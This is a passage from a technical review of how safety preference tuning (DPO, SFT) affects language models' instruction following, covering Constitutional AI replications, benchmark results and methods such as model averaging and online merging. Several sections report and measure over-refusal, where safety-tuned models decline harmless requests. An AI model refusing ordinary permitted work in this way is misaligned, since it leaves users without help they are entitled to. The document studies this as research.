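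The final model also ended some answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help. Zhang traced this to the SFT data, in which many revised answers ended with repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat itself before it saw any preference pairs. It has no MT-Bench score from after SFT and before DPO, so the results don't show how much of the fall in score came from DPO.

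The repetition might also explain why performance dropped most on the second turn. If a first answer ends with a long string of farewells, that text remains in the conversation when the model answers the follow-up. The revisions and the Alpaca-GPT4 examples were also single exchanges, so neither SFT dataset included examples of continuing a conversation.

### Why the results differ

The two recipes have little in common beyond their harmful prompts and principles.

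| | Mistral replication | Llama replication |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pretrained model after SFT on UltraChat | Pretrained model after SFT on Alpaca-GPT4 |
| Author of the safety answers | Mistral 7B Instruct, a finished chat model | The model in training |
| Safety data in SFT | Mixed with all of UltraChat | 10,000 revisions, with no ordinary requests |
| How the pairs got their labels | The revised answer counted as better | GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer |
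| Preference data | Safety pairs, apparently with *UltraFeedback* added | About 5,000 safety pairs only |
| Precaution against faulty text | Example revisions, to prevent stray opening phrases | None before training |
| MT-Bench | 6.25 to 6.38 after SFT, no significant loss found after DPO | 6.05 to 5.46 after both stages |

The ordinary data seems the most likely explanation. Hugging Face warns that the SFT data must include enough helpful examples to keep the revisions from weakening the model. The DPO data for its sarcastic version also included *UltraFeedback*, and the data for the standard version probably did too. In the Llama replication, the last 15,000 or so examples all involved harmful prompts, and none rewarded the model for doing an ordinary task well.

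Answer quality is another plausible cause. Mistral 7B Instruct probably wrote cleaner revisions than a pretrained Llama that had only just been trained to follow instructions. The emojis show that the Llama data contained errors that training could amplify.

Zhang suggests that small models aren't good enough to improve themselves this way, while the 52-billion-parameter model in *Constitutional AI* was. But the replication tested only one size, and Mistral 7B is slightly smaller than Llama 3-8B. Size could still matter for writing the revisions, since the pretrained Mistral model didn't have to learn from its own revisions. To find the cause, someone would have to change one part of the recipe at a time, starting with ordinary conversations in the Llama training data.

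Zhang later tested the cleaning step in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings from the revisions, and again from the answers used in the preference pairs. Zhang instructed it to leave every refusal as strong as before. Training then went smoothly. The model raised the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one in 68 percent of pairs, and its outputs stayed about as varied as before.

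Zhang concludes that cleaning prevented the collapse, but did not rerun MT-Bench, the attack test or the measures of repetition. The training curves are weak evidence by themselves because, as Zhang observes, they resemble the healthy part of the curves from the first replication, whose final model collapsed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a case in which DPO separated the training pairs almost perfectly without changing the model's freely written answers at all. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two given texts, while a model writing freely has to choose the first word itself. Zhang's follow-up also used about twice as many preference pairs as the original, so even a better MT-Bench score wouldn't show that cleaning was responsible.

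### Refusal and lost ability

A safety-tuned model can score worse because it has become less capable or because it declines to answer. Suppose it refuses a share $q$ of the questions, the judge gives each refusal a score of $r$, and its other answers average $a$. Its overall score is then

$$S=(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

These invented models have the same overall score for different reasons. The judge gives a refusal 1 out of 10.

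| Model | Questions refused (%) | Average when it answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Refuses too often | 10 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Writes worse answers | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A model that refuses a harmless request and a model that answers it badly both fail to follow the user's instruction. But the model that refuses still has the ability to answer, and a developer might recover the lost points by teaching it which requests are harmless. Counting the refusals separates the two cases. Any comparison of the remaining answers has to use the same questions before and after tuning, because a model may refuse the questions it would have answered badly.

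On IFEval, a refusal will usually fail an instruction about length or keywords, though it can pass a ban on commas.

Zhang suggests that the MT-Bench score fell because the model may decline toxic questions. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks, so refusals would lower the score only if the model also declined harmless questions. If the judge gave each refusal a 1, about 19 refusals among the 80 second-turn answers would account for the whole fall in the second-turn score. The paper doesn't report how many answers were refusals.

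Over-refusal tests such as XSTest, FalseReject and OR-Bench measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A judge marks each reply as an answer or a refusal. Some papers report the share of requests the model refused and others the share it answered, so whether a higher number is better depends on the paper.

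*SafeEvo* (2026) measures ability and over-refusal separately after DPO on safety pairs. It tests ability with MMLU, GSM8K and a common-sense test, and over-refusal with harmless prompts from XSTest and BeaverTails.

In one comparison, *PolicyAlign* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct safety guidance through in-context learning, which adds material to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. In another, it used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety data. A higher XSTest score appears to mean fewer needless refusals.

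| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | XSTest | Average of three tests of knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.0 | 24.74 |
| Material added to the prompt | 68.8 | 25.14 |
| SFT on safety data | 73.2 | 21.25 |

The added text can't have erased any ability from the parameters, and the average score on the ability tests stayed about the same, but the XSTest score fell by 23 points. After SFT, both the ability average and the XSTest score fell. Neither row involves preference pairs, but the first row is good evidence that a model can become much more reluctant to answer without becoming less capable.

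Experiments with safety pairs also need to test whether a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused every request would do perfectly on a test of harmful answers. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the dataset's labels for which answer was safer. On four outside safety tests, the average share of successful attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 46 percent to 23 percent with ordinary DPO and to 2 percent with their own variant. They measured refusals of harmless requests separately, using OR-Bench.

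Kumar and Smith (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report that their version of DPO reduced harmful answers while preserving general capabilities and keeping over-refusal near zero, across three model families and three training seeds. Training on safety pairs therefore does not have to cause heavy over-refusal. Measured over-refusal also depends on the test prompts, since a model could pass an easy test and fail a hard one.

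### BeaverTails and HH-RLHF

How much instruction-following ability a model loses may depend on the content of the safe answers. Many of the harmless answers in HH-RLHF just decline to help, while those in BeaverTails, another safety dataset, tend to explain more. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares the two datasets under SFT and DPO, using methods that train only a small set of added parameters. The experiments used five random seeds, and each run had 700 steps of 16 examples.

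The table gives results for the safety half of each dataset, in percent. BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning, and AlpacaEval tests judged chat quality.

| Starting model | Training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | None | 59.0 | 39.5 | – |
| | SFT, HH-RLHF | 55.4 | 40.2 | 0.9 |
| | SFT, BeaverTails | 58.3 | 40.9 | 7.3 |
| | DPO, HH-RLHF | 48.4 | 14.9 | 0.5 |
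| | DPO, BeaverTails | 59.0 | 40.2 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 53.5 | 38.5 | – |
| | SFT, HH-RLHF | 50.7 | 35.6 | 2.2 |
| | SFT, BeaverTails | 51.8 | 36.6 | 7.7 |
| | DPO, HH-RLHF | 52.7 | 37.8 | 4.7 |
| | DPO, BeaverTails | 52.9 | 39.2 | 13.0 |

DPO on HH-RLHF's safety pairs lowered the pretrained model's score by more than 10 points on MMLU and almost 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. The same pairs lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's score by less than one point on each. The severe loss therefore occurred when DPO followed pretraining with no SFT in between, which is unusual in practice. BIG-Bench Hard counts only exact answers as correct, so a model that had learned to refuse or ramble could also have scored badly without losing its ability to reason. The paper does not report how often the models refused on these tests.

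A finished chat model can still lose more instruction-following ability than Mistral 7B Instruct did. Kim and colleagues' Llama model lost 6.4 points on IFEval after DPO on the same half of HH-RLHF, but they updated all of its parameters and trained on all of the pairs.

BeaverTails gave better results than HH-RLHF on every test in the table. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the gap is largest on AlpacaEval, the test closest to everyday instruction following. BeaverTails' more informative answers may be the reason, but the datasets differ in other ways. HH-RLHF contains multi-turn conversations, while BeaverTails contains single exchanges, like the AlpacaEval questions. The experimenters built the BeaverTails safety pairs by matching an answer marked safe with one marked unsafe. In HH-RLHF, workers only had to pick the less harmful answer, so the contrast within a pair may be much weaker.

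The paper gives no AlpacaEval score for the untuned models, so it can't show whether safety pairs lowered chat quality. Its AlpacaEval scores after DPO do allow a comparison between the safety and helpfulness halves of each dataset, with the same number of training examples.

| Chat model and dataset | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, HH-RLHF | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, BeaverTails | 13.0 | 15.3 |
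| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Vicuna 7B, BeaverTails | 10.0 | 11.9 |

Models trained on safety pairs scored two to four points lower than those trained on helpfulness pairs in three of the four comparisons. This is some evidence that safety content leads to worse chat quality than helpfulness content. The choice of dataset mattered more for Mistral, which scored higher even with BeaverTails safety pairs than with HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs.

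The pretrained Mistral model also developed a serious fault that its stable MMLU scores didn't show. After DPO on BeaverTails safety pairs, its score for non-toxic text fell from 1.3 to −3.7. With the helpfulness pairs, the non-toxicity score fell to −9.4. The experimenters suggest that a model without instruction tuning can't represent the preference properly.

Mixing the safety and helpfulness pairs did not help. Training on safety pairs alone raised Mistral 7B Instruct's non-toxicity score from 1.3 to 3.5. With the mixture, that score fell to about zero, and the BIG-Bench Hard score was one point lower than before training. The experimenters suspect that similar prompts had conflicting answers in the two halves of the mixture. The number of training steps was also fixed, so each helpfulness pair replaced a safety pair. Adding ordinary data, as in the Mistral replication of *Constitutional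 AI*, may therefore help only if it doesn't contradict the safety data.

### Refusals that the model wouldn't write

Safety pairs often contain refusals written by people or by other models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals for the chosen answers in such pairs. In one version people wrote the refusals, and in the other the small language model being trained wrote its own, following a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Training on the human refusals made the model refuse more often and lose earlier abilities, while training on its own refusals did neither. The report attributes the difference to the low probability that the model gave the human refusals before training.

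*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly argues that many safety pairs ignore the context of the request and reinforce refusals that are unnatural for the model, which then learns a shortcut for refusing.

However, self-written answers don't guarantee a good result. In the Llama replication, the model wrote both answers in every pair, and its second-turn score still fell by a point. If the model's own text is faulty, training on it can make the fault worse.

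Outside text-only models, *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) describes a loss that over-refusal tests wouldn't catch. It tested whether models that read images and text recognise a danger that the user hasn't mentioned. Qwen3-4B scored 0.58 before safety training, 0.49 after DPO on pairs from one safety dataset, and 0.30 after DPO on pairs from another. The paper suggests that the model's reasoning about hazards was already better than the reasoning reflected in the preference labels, so training pushed it towards simpler, template-like answers. The same thing could happen to a strong chat model trained on old or simple safety answers, although recognising hazards in images and text is a different case from following instructions in text.

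### Training on a company's written rules

Some value data covers much more than refusal. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built preference pairs from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The researchers drew ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from it. For each set, one AI model wrote requests meant to make another model break a rule. When a request worked, the rule-breaking answer became the rejected one. The researchers then gave the rules to the model they wanted to train, which wrote the chosen answer.

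Each set of rules had between 277 and 720 pairs. Wang and colleagues trained three chat models separately on each of the ten sets, producing 30 models, and measured IFEval, MT-Bench and over-refusal scores before and after training. The ranges below cover all ten sets. On XSTest, a lower score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | IFEval (%) | MT-Bench | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
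| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.9 → 11.9–22.0 | 5.57 → 5.78–6.90 | 27.8 → 25.1–28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6 → 15.3–20.3 | 6.68 → 7.49–8.27 | 50.9 → 30.5–35.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 13.6 → 13.6–27.1 | 5.39 → 7.17–8.29 | 50.9 → 27.1–35.6 |

None of the 30 models scored lower on IFEval or MT-Bench than before. Needless refusals fell sharply in two of the three model families and barely changed in the third. The models also followed the rules more often, with Llama's average compliance rising from 0.73 to 0.80. If accurate, these results are the best so far for training on values.

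The low starting scores are a reason for caution. Kim and colleagues measured 80.6 percent on IFEval for the same Llama model, nearly seven times the figure here. Something in this test set-up must have lowered the baseline, perhaps the prompt format or a limit on answer length. If so, some of the improvement could come from the models adapting to the set-up, and a real loss of ability could go unnoticed.

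The IFEval test also seems to have used only 59 prompts instead of the usual 541, since all of the scores are multiples of 1/59. Llama's largest gain, about ten points, would then be six more prompts answered correctly.

Before using the preference pairs, Wang and colleagues also ran SFT on about 4,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and they continued with some SFT during the preference stage. The full method did better than SFT alone on rule compliance, but they don't give that comparison for IFEval or MT-Bench. The ordinary instructions might have raised those scores or hidden a drop caused by the preference pairs. The MT-Bench figures are also averages of both turns, so they can't show whether any model got worse at follow-ups.

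### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reports of a large "safety tax" mostly concern training other than preference tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used SFT on harmful questions paired with refusals, without rejected answers or preference tuning.

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model s1.1-32B was trained for five passes over 1,000 examples. Every example in the DirectRefusal dataset has the same kind of short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request. The three ability tests cover competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

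| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved average accuracy, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions. GPQA was the only ability test for the other two reasoning models, and DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores on it by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one of those scores by just one point, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that this was because a related model had written the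 SafeChain examples.

Five training passes over nearly identical short reasoning could teach a model to stop reasoning early on any question, including mathematics problems it might still be able to solve if it reasoned for longer. But short reasoning isn't necessarily harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

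*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. Separating the effect of the safety content from that of the training stage as a whole would require training the same model on 1,000 harmless examples with equally short reasoning. If accuracy fell as far, the cause would be the form of the examples.

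## Methods that limit the loss

Developers can try to protect a model's earlier abilities by changing the loss function, adding ordinary data, or combining the tuned model with the version from before tuning. Most of these methods also limit what the model learns from the preference pairs, because they keep it close to its starting point. Many experiments measure only knowledge, reading or reasoning, so they don't show whether a method preserves instruction following.

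### A larger β

The simplest control in DPO is $\beta$. In the earlier example based on Pan and colleagues' formula, a $\beta$ of 0.1 made an answer about 58 times as likely before rescaling. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would make it only 2.25 times as likely.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, ran DPO on an SFT version of Qwen1.5-7B, using UltraFeedback and different values of $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ raised the model's average score on 12 benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, but lowered its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores. A very low $\beta$ hurt both sets of scores. At 0.001, the model scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, down from 6.97 before DPO.

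RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model involves a similar choice. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tried penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that the larger ones only partly prevented the loss of earlier abilities. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its highest reward. Signs of collapse included sudden refusals to answer and incomplete sentences, so too weak a penalty can also ruin instruction following.

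### An SFT term on the chosen answer

A larger $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer stays likely, because the DPO loss still depends only on the margin. A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

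The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the SFT term. *3D-Properties* (2024) explains why the term helps late in training. DPO's push on the chosen answer fades as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, but the push from the SFT term continues. For a single pair with margin $M$, the combined upward push on the chosen answer's log-probability is $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)+\lambda$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO part falls from 0.05 at $M = 0$ to about 0.0007 at $M = 50$.

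*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval score at 0.03. At 0.5, the weighted SFT loss was about as large as the DPO loss when training began. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the SFT loss before weighting must have been about 1.4. This suggests that it was averaged over tokens, since a sum over a long answer would be far larger. The same $\lambda$ could therefore be much too large in code that sums over tokens. AlpacaEval measures judged chat quality, so 0.03 may not be the best value for preserving other abilities.

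The SFT term addresses likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely during training. Training still makes the rejected answers less likely, and the term applies only to requests in the training pairs. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that the term can reduce displacement, but in their experiments it helped less than choosing better pairs. Yuan's model lost 30 points on the routing task even though its loss included an SFT term.

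A strong SFT term could also do harm if the chosen answers are poor, since imitating weak answers made Geng and colleagues' Llama model much worse on IFEval.

### Ordinary examples and earlier training data

Kim and colleagues limited the loss by keeping only low-risk pairs. Developers can also add examples that reward the abilities they want to keep. The two replications of *Constitutional AI* suggest, but don't prove, that this helps.

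A half-and-half mixture is a simple way to combine safety and helpfulness preferences. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one as a baseline, alongside DPO on safety preferences alone and on helpfulness preferences alone. The mixture can cancel the benefit of the safety pairs, as it did for Mistral 7B Instruct.

Replay means training on data from an earlier stage again. In 2022, OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by mixing updates on pretraining text into RLHF. Lin and colleagues write the objective as

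$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part of the objective is the average reward for the model's answers, and the second rewards the model for predicting text from the pretraining data $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$. For InstructGPT, adding the second part recovered most of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation, but less than a fifth of the performance lost on DROP.

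Lin and colleagues tested replay on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay beat model averaging, described below, on reading comprehension, but did worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that the sample covered too little of the pretraining data to protect every ability. The largest replay set had 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13 percent of the full 1.2 trillion. (The paper puts this at about 0.03 percent, which would match a replay set the size of the alignment data.)

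Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders often can't replay it. Replaying pretraining text is also an indirect way to protect instruction following, because models learn it mostly in later stages. Replaying SFT conversations would target instruction following more directly, and replaying multi-turn conversations could do the same for answering follow-up questions.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

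General data can also be used to correct the direction of each safety update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, first calculate the gradients for a few small sets of general examples. These gradients show which parameter changes would affect performance on those examples. Before each update, they subtract the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies in the same directions:

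$$\tilde g=g-U(U^{\top}g)$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the general gradient points along (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (3, 4). The corrected gradient is then (0, 4). A small enough gradient descent step using it lowers the safety loss and leaves the loss on the general examples almost unchanged.

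However, the model can't use the removed part to learn about safety. If refusing a harmful request requires changes to the first parameter, the model will learn to refuse more slowly or not at all. The protection also covers only the abilities that the general examples represent, and it becomes less accurate as steps get larger. The general directions shift during training, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them periodically.

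The tests covered ten benchmarks, including IFEval. With SFT followed by DPO, the method raised the average gain from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But this average combines safety scores with ability scores, so it doesn't show how much instruction following the method preserved.

### Averaging the models from before and after tuning

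Model averaging requires no extra training. The developer keeps the parameters from before preference tuning, $\theta_0$, and combines them with the tuned parameters, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

If a weight was 0.30 before tuning and 0.70 afterwards, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50. Setting it to 0.2 gives 0.38, which is closer to the earlier model. The same calculation applies to every averaged weight. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be averaged and still work, though averaging two unrelated networks this way would probably produce nonsense.

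Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenLLaMA-3B on user-shared conversations, then tuned it on helpfulness and harmlessness data. In their main experiments, they had the model generate 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the model's reward rose, its reading comprehension and translation scores fell, while its common sense scores rose at first and then fell.

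Researchers compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters, and training the model to match its earlier predictions. Every method preserved some ability but lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging gave the best balance between the two in nearly all cases, and it also outperformed RLHF's drift penalty in a separate comparison. They recommend setting $\alpha$ to 0.2, which reduced the loss of ability without lowering the reward in their tests.

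A model can keep the full reward even when 80 percent of each weight's value comes from its earlier version. Lin and colleagues suggest that the earlier and later versions rely on partly different features of the text, so averaging them gives the combined model more features to use. In their simplified theory, any one feature may fail, but a varied set is less likely to fail all at once. This advantage disappears if both versions use the same features.

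The theory predicts that averaging should help most in the early layers, where different tasks probably share basic features such as the meanings of words. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on the ability tests.

They then let $\alpha$ differ between the groups while keeping its mean fixed, and chose the combination with the highest reward. They applied this version to Zephyr-7B, the DPO-trained model from Tunstall and colleagues, with a mean $\alpha$ of 0.2.

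| Test | Zephyr-7B | After averaging by layer group |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | 8.10 | 9.32 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense (% correct) | 66.34 | 66.55 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

All four scores rose slightly. None of these tests directly checks whether the model follows explicit constraints or handles multi-turn conversation. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) adds that Lin and colleagues did not study calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or the variety of the model's outputs.

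Developers still use averaging. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models adapted through SFT to Wolof, a West African language. The developers then ran DPO on about 234,000 general-purpose pairs, none of them in Wolof, to strengthen ordinary assistant behaviour without losing the new language. They also tried averaging to keep the adapted model near the original. After SFT, the best mixture weighted the original model at 0.4 and the adapted one at 0.6. After DPO, they averaged the original, SFT and DPO models equally.

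### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues found that averaging once at the end often gives up some of the improvement in chat quality. Their alternative, online merging, changes the parameters slightly at each step of training. One version, OnDARE, uses the update

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta)+\alpha\,F(\tau)$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the ordinary training update, and $\tau$ is the difference between the SFT model and the pretrained model. $F$ keeps a random selection of those changes and sets the rest to zero. The last term therefore repeats a tiny part of what SFT did, to keep training in a direction compatible with SFT. Unlike ordinary averaging, it doesn't pull the parameters back to the SFT model.

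Here $\alpha$ has to be very small. The smallest model had its best benchmark average at $\alpha = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, and large values made training unstable. That model still trained stably when $F$ discarded 99.95 percent of the changes at each step.

Lu and colleagues tested online merging with DPO on UltraFeedback. In the table, ordinary DPO uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, "tuned β" uses the best value they found by search, and "averaged" is a simple weighted average made after training.

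| Model and test | Before DPO | DPO | DPO, tuned β | DPO, averaged | DPO with OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, IFEval | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, MT-Bench | 4.37 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.56 | 4.83 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, benchmark average | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, IFEval | 34.3 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MT-Bench | 6.97 | 7.18 | 6.95 | 6.90 | 7.30 |
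| Qwen1.5-7B, benchmark average | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench | 7.97 | 8.04 | 8.12 | 8.15 | 8.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, benchmark average | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |

Ordinary DPO did not lower IFEval scores in any of these models, so the experiment can't test whether a method restores lost instruction following. For Qwen1.5-7B, DPO raised the score by 3.7 points and averaging then reduced it by 2.3. Because averaging can undo improvements as well as damage, a developer should check how tuning affected instruction following before using averaging.

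OnDARE scored higher than ordinary DPO in all nine rows, but the individual gains are small. Its IFEval advantage of 0.8 to 2.3 points is within the margin of error for 541 prompts, and its largest MT-Bench gain is 0.24. Lu and colleagues also searched over several settings for each method, which can make the best result look better than it would on new tests.

Online merging helped more when $\beta$ was very low. At $\beta = 0.001$, ordinary DPO reduced Qwen1.5-7B's MT-Bench score to 6.25, while OnTIES, a second version of the method, kept it above 6.9. With IPO, another preference-tuning loss, both versions raised the MT-Bench score but lowered the benchmark average by about one point.

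The method also needs extra memory to store $\tau$. It doesn't work with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, unless the SFT stage used LoRA too.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the second turn of MT-Bench separately for a method with adjustable alignment strength, applied to a Qwen2-7B model after SFT. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report that turn separately.

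| Alignment strength | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.14 | 7.48 |
| 1.0 | 8.56 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 7.21 |
| 2.0 | 8.51 | 7.06 |

The second-turn score fell steadily as the strength increased from its weakest setting, while the first-turn score stayed about the same from 1.0 upwards. The 0.42-point fall could still be noise, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions. These models had an extra pass of SFT on multi-turn conversations and scored higher on the second turn than earlier versions without it. More training on conversations before alignment may therefore offset some of the loss.

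### Keeping quality on a different kind of text

A model may also do well on requests like those in its preference pairs and badly on others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested ways to prevent this. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summarizing news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person.

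The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model write a group of answers and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| SFT data | Preference data | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news | GRPO, Reddit | GRPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 87.7 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 60.7 |
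| News | Reddit | 67.8 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 95.8 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 80.2 |

Adding news to the SFT data raised DPO's win rate on news by ten points and lowered it by only two on Reddit. SFT on news alone did not improve DPO's win rate on news and lowered it by 22 points on Reddit. A second round of SFT, on Reddit summaries, raised DPO's win rate on news from 56.8 to 65.6 percent. Without any SFT, DPO had its lowest win rate on news, 38.3 percent.

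The synthetic pairs produced the highest win rates. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the chosen summaries, and the rejected ones were the dataset's original human summaries. The test also compared summaries with human ones, so training rewarded almost exactly what the judge measured. The judge may also prefer the style of a large language model. Both could inflate the results. On news, SFT on the synthetic summaries alone won 83.4 percent of comparisons, five points more than SFT followed by DPO, so the preference stage wasn't responsible for the success there.

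These high win rates came with much less variety. Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and scored how much the summaries differed in meaning, where zero is no difference. Models trained with DPO and similar methods on the synthetic pairs scored 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.23 for DPO on Reddit data alone. Variety in wording also fell, from about 0.86 to 0.51. Near-identical outputs may be fine for a news service that needs summaries, but they could be a problem for a user who asks for several different slogans.

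Using a tenth of the synthetic data gave almost the same results. DPO's win rate on news fell from 78.5 to 77.1 percent. A developer therefore may not need many examples of the new kind of text.

The training objective mattered too. When both SFT and preference tuning used only Reddit data, win rates on news were between 51 and 60 percent for four of the five objectives, but only 35 percent for ORPO, which uses no reference model. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the adaptation strategy matters more than the objective. The results vary by task, though. In a second experiment, they trained models on engineering forum answers and tested them on cooking questions, and the change of subject made little difference to most win rates.

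These experiments measure the quality of summaries and forum answers. They don't test whether the models kept their knowledge or still met explicit constraints.

### The methods compared

The table summarises the methods and how researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it needs | Loss it addresses | Tested on instruction following? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger β | A search for a suitable value | General drift from the starting model | Yes, on IFEval and MT-Bench |
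| SFT term | Good chosen answers and a suitable λ | Chosen answers becoming less likely | Partly, on AlpacaEval and Yuan's exact-format tasks |
| Mixing in ordinary examples | General-purpose data that doesn't contradict the safety data | Over-refusal and neglect of ordinary tasks | Yes, on MT-Bench, but without a clean comparison |
| Replaying pretraining text | Access to the original text and more computing time | Forgotten knowledge and language skills | No in Lin and colleagues' comparison, which used reading, common sense and translation tests |
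| Correcting safety gradients | Small sets of general examples and regular extra gradient calculations | Safety updates that conflict with chosen abilities | Yes, on IFEval as part of a wider average |
| Averaging models | The parameters from before and after tuning | Any change caused by tuning, including improvements | Yes, on IFEval and MT-Bench, though Lin and colleagues used mainly other tests |
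| Online merging | The SFT and pretrained parameters, and more memory | Forgetting during training, especially with a low β | Yes, on IFEval and MT-Bench, but DPO had caused no IFEval loss to repair |
| SFT on a mixture of old and new kinds of text | Example answers for the new kind of text | Poor quality outside the preference data | No, only on summaries and forum answers |
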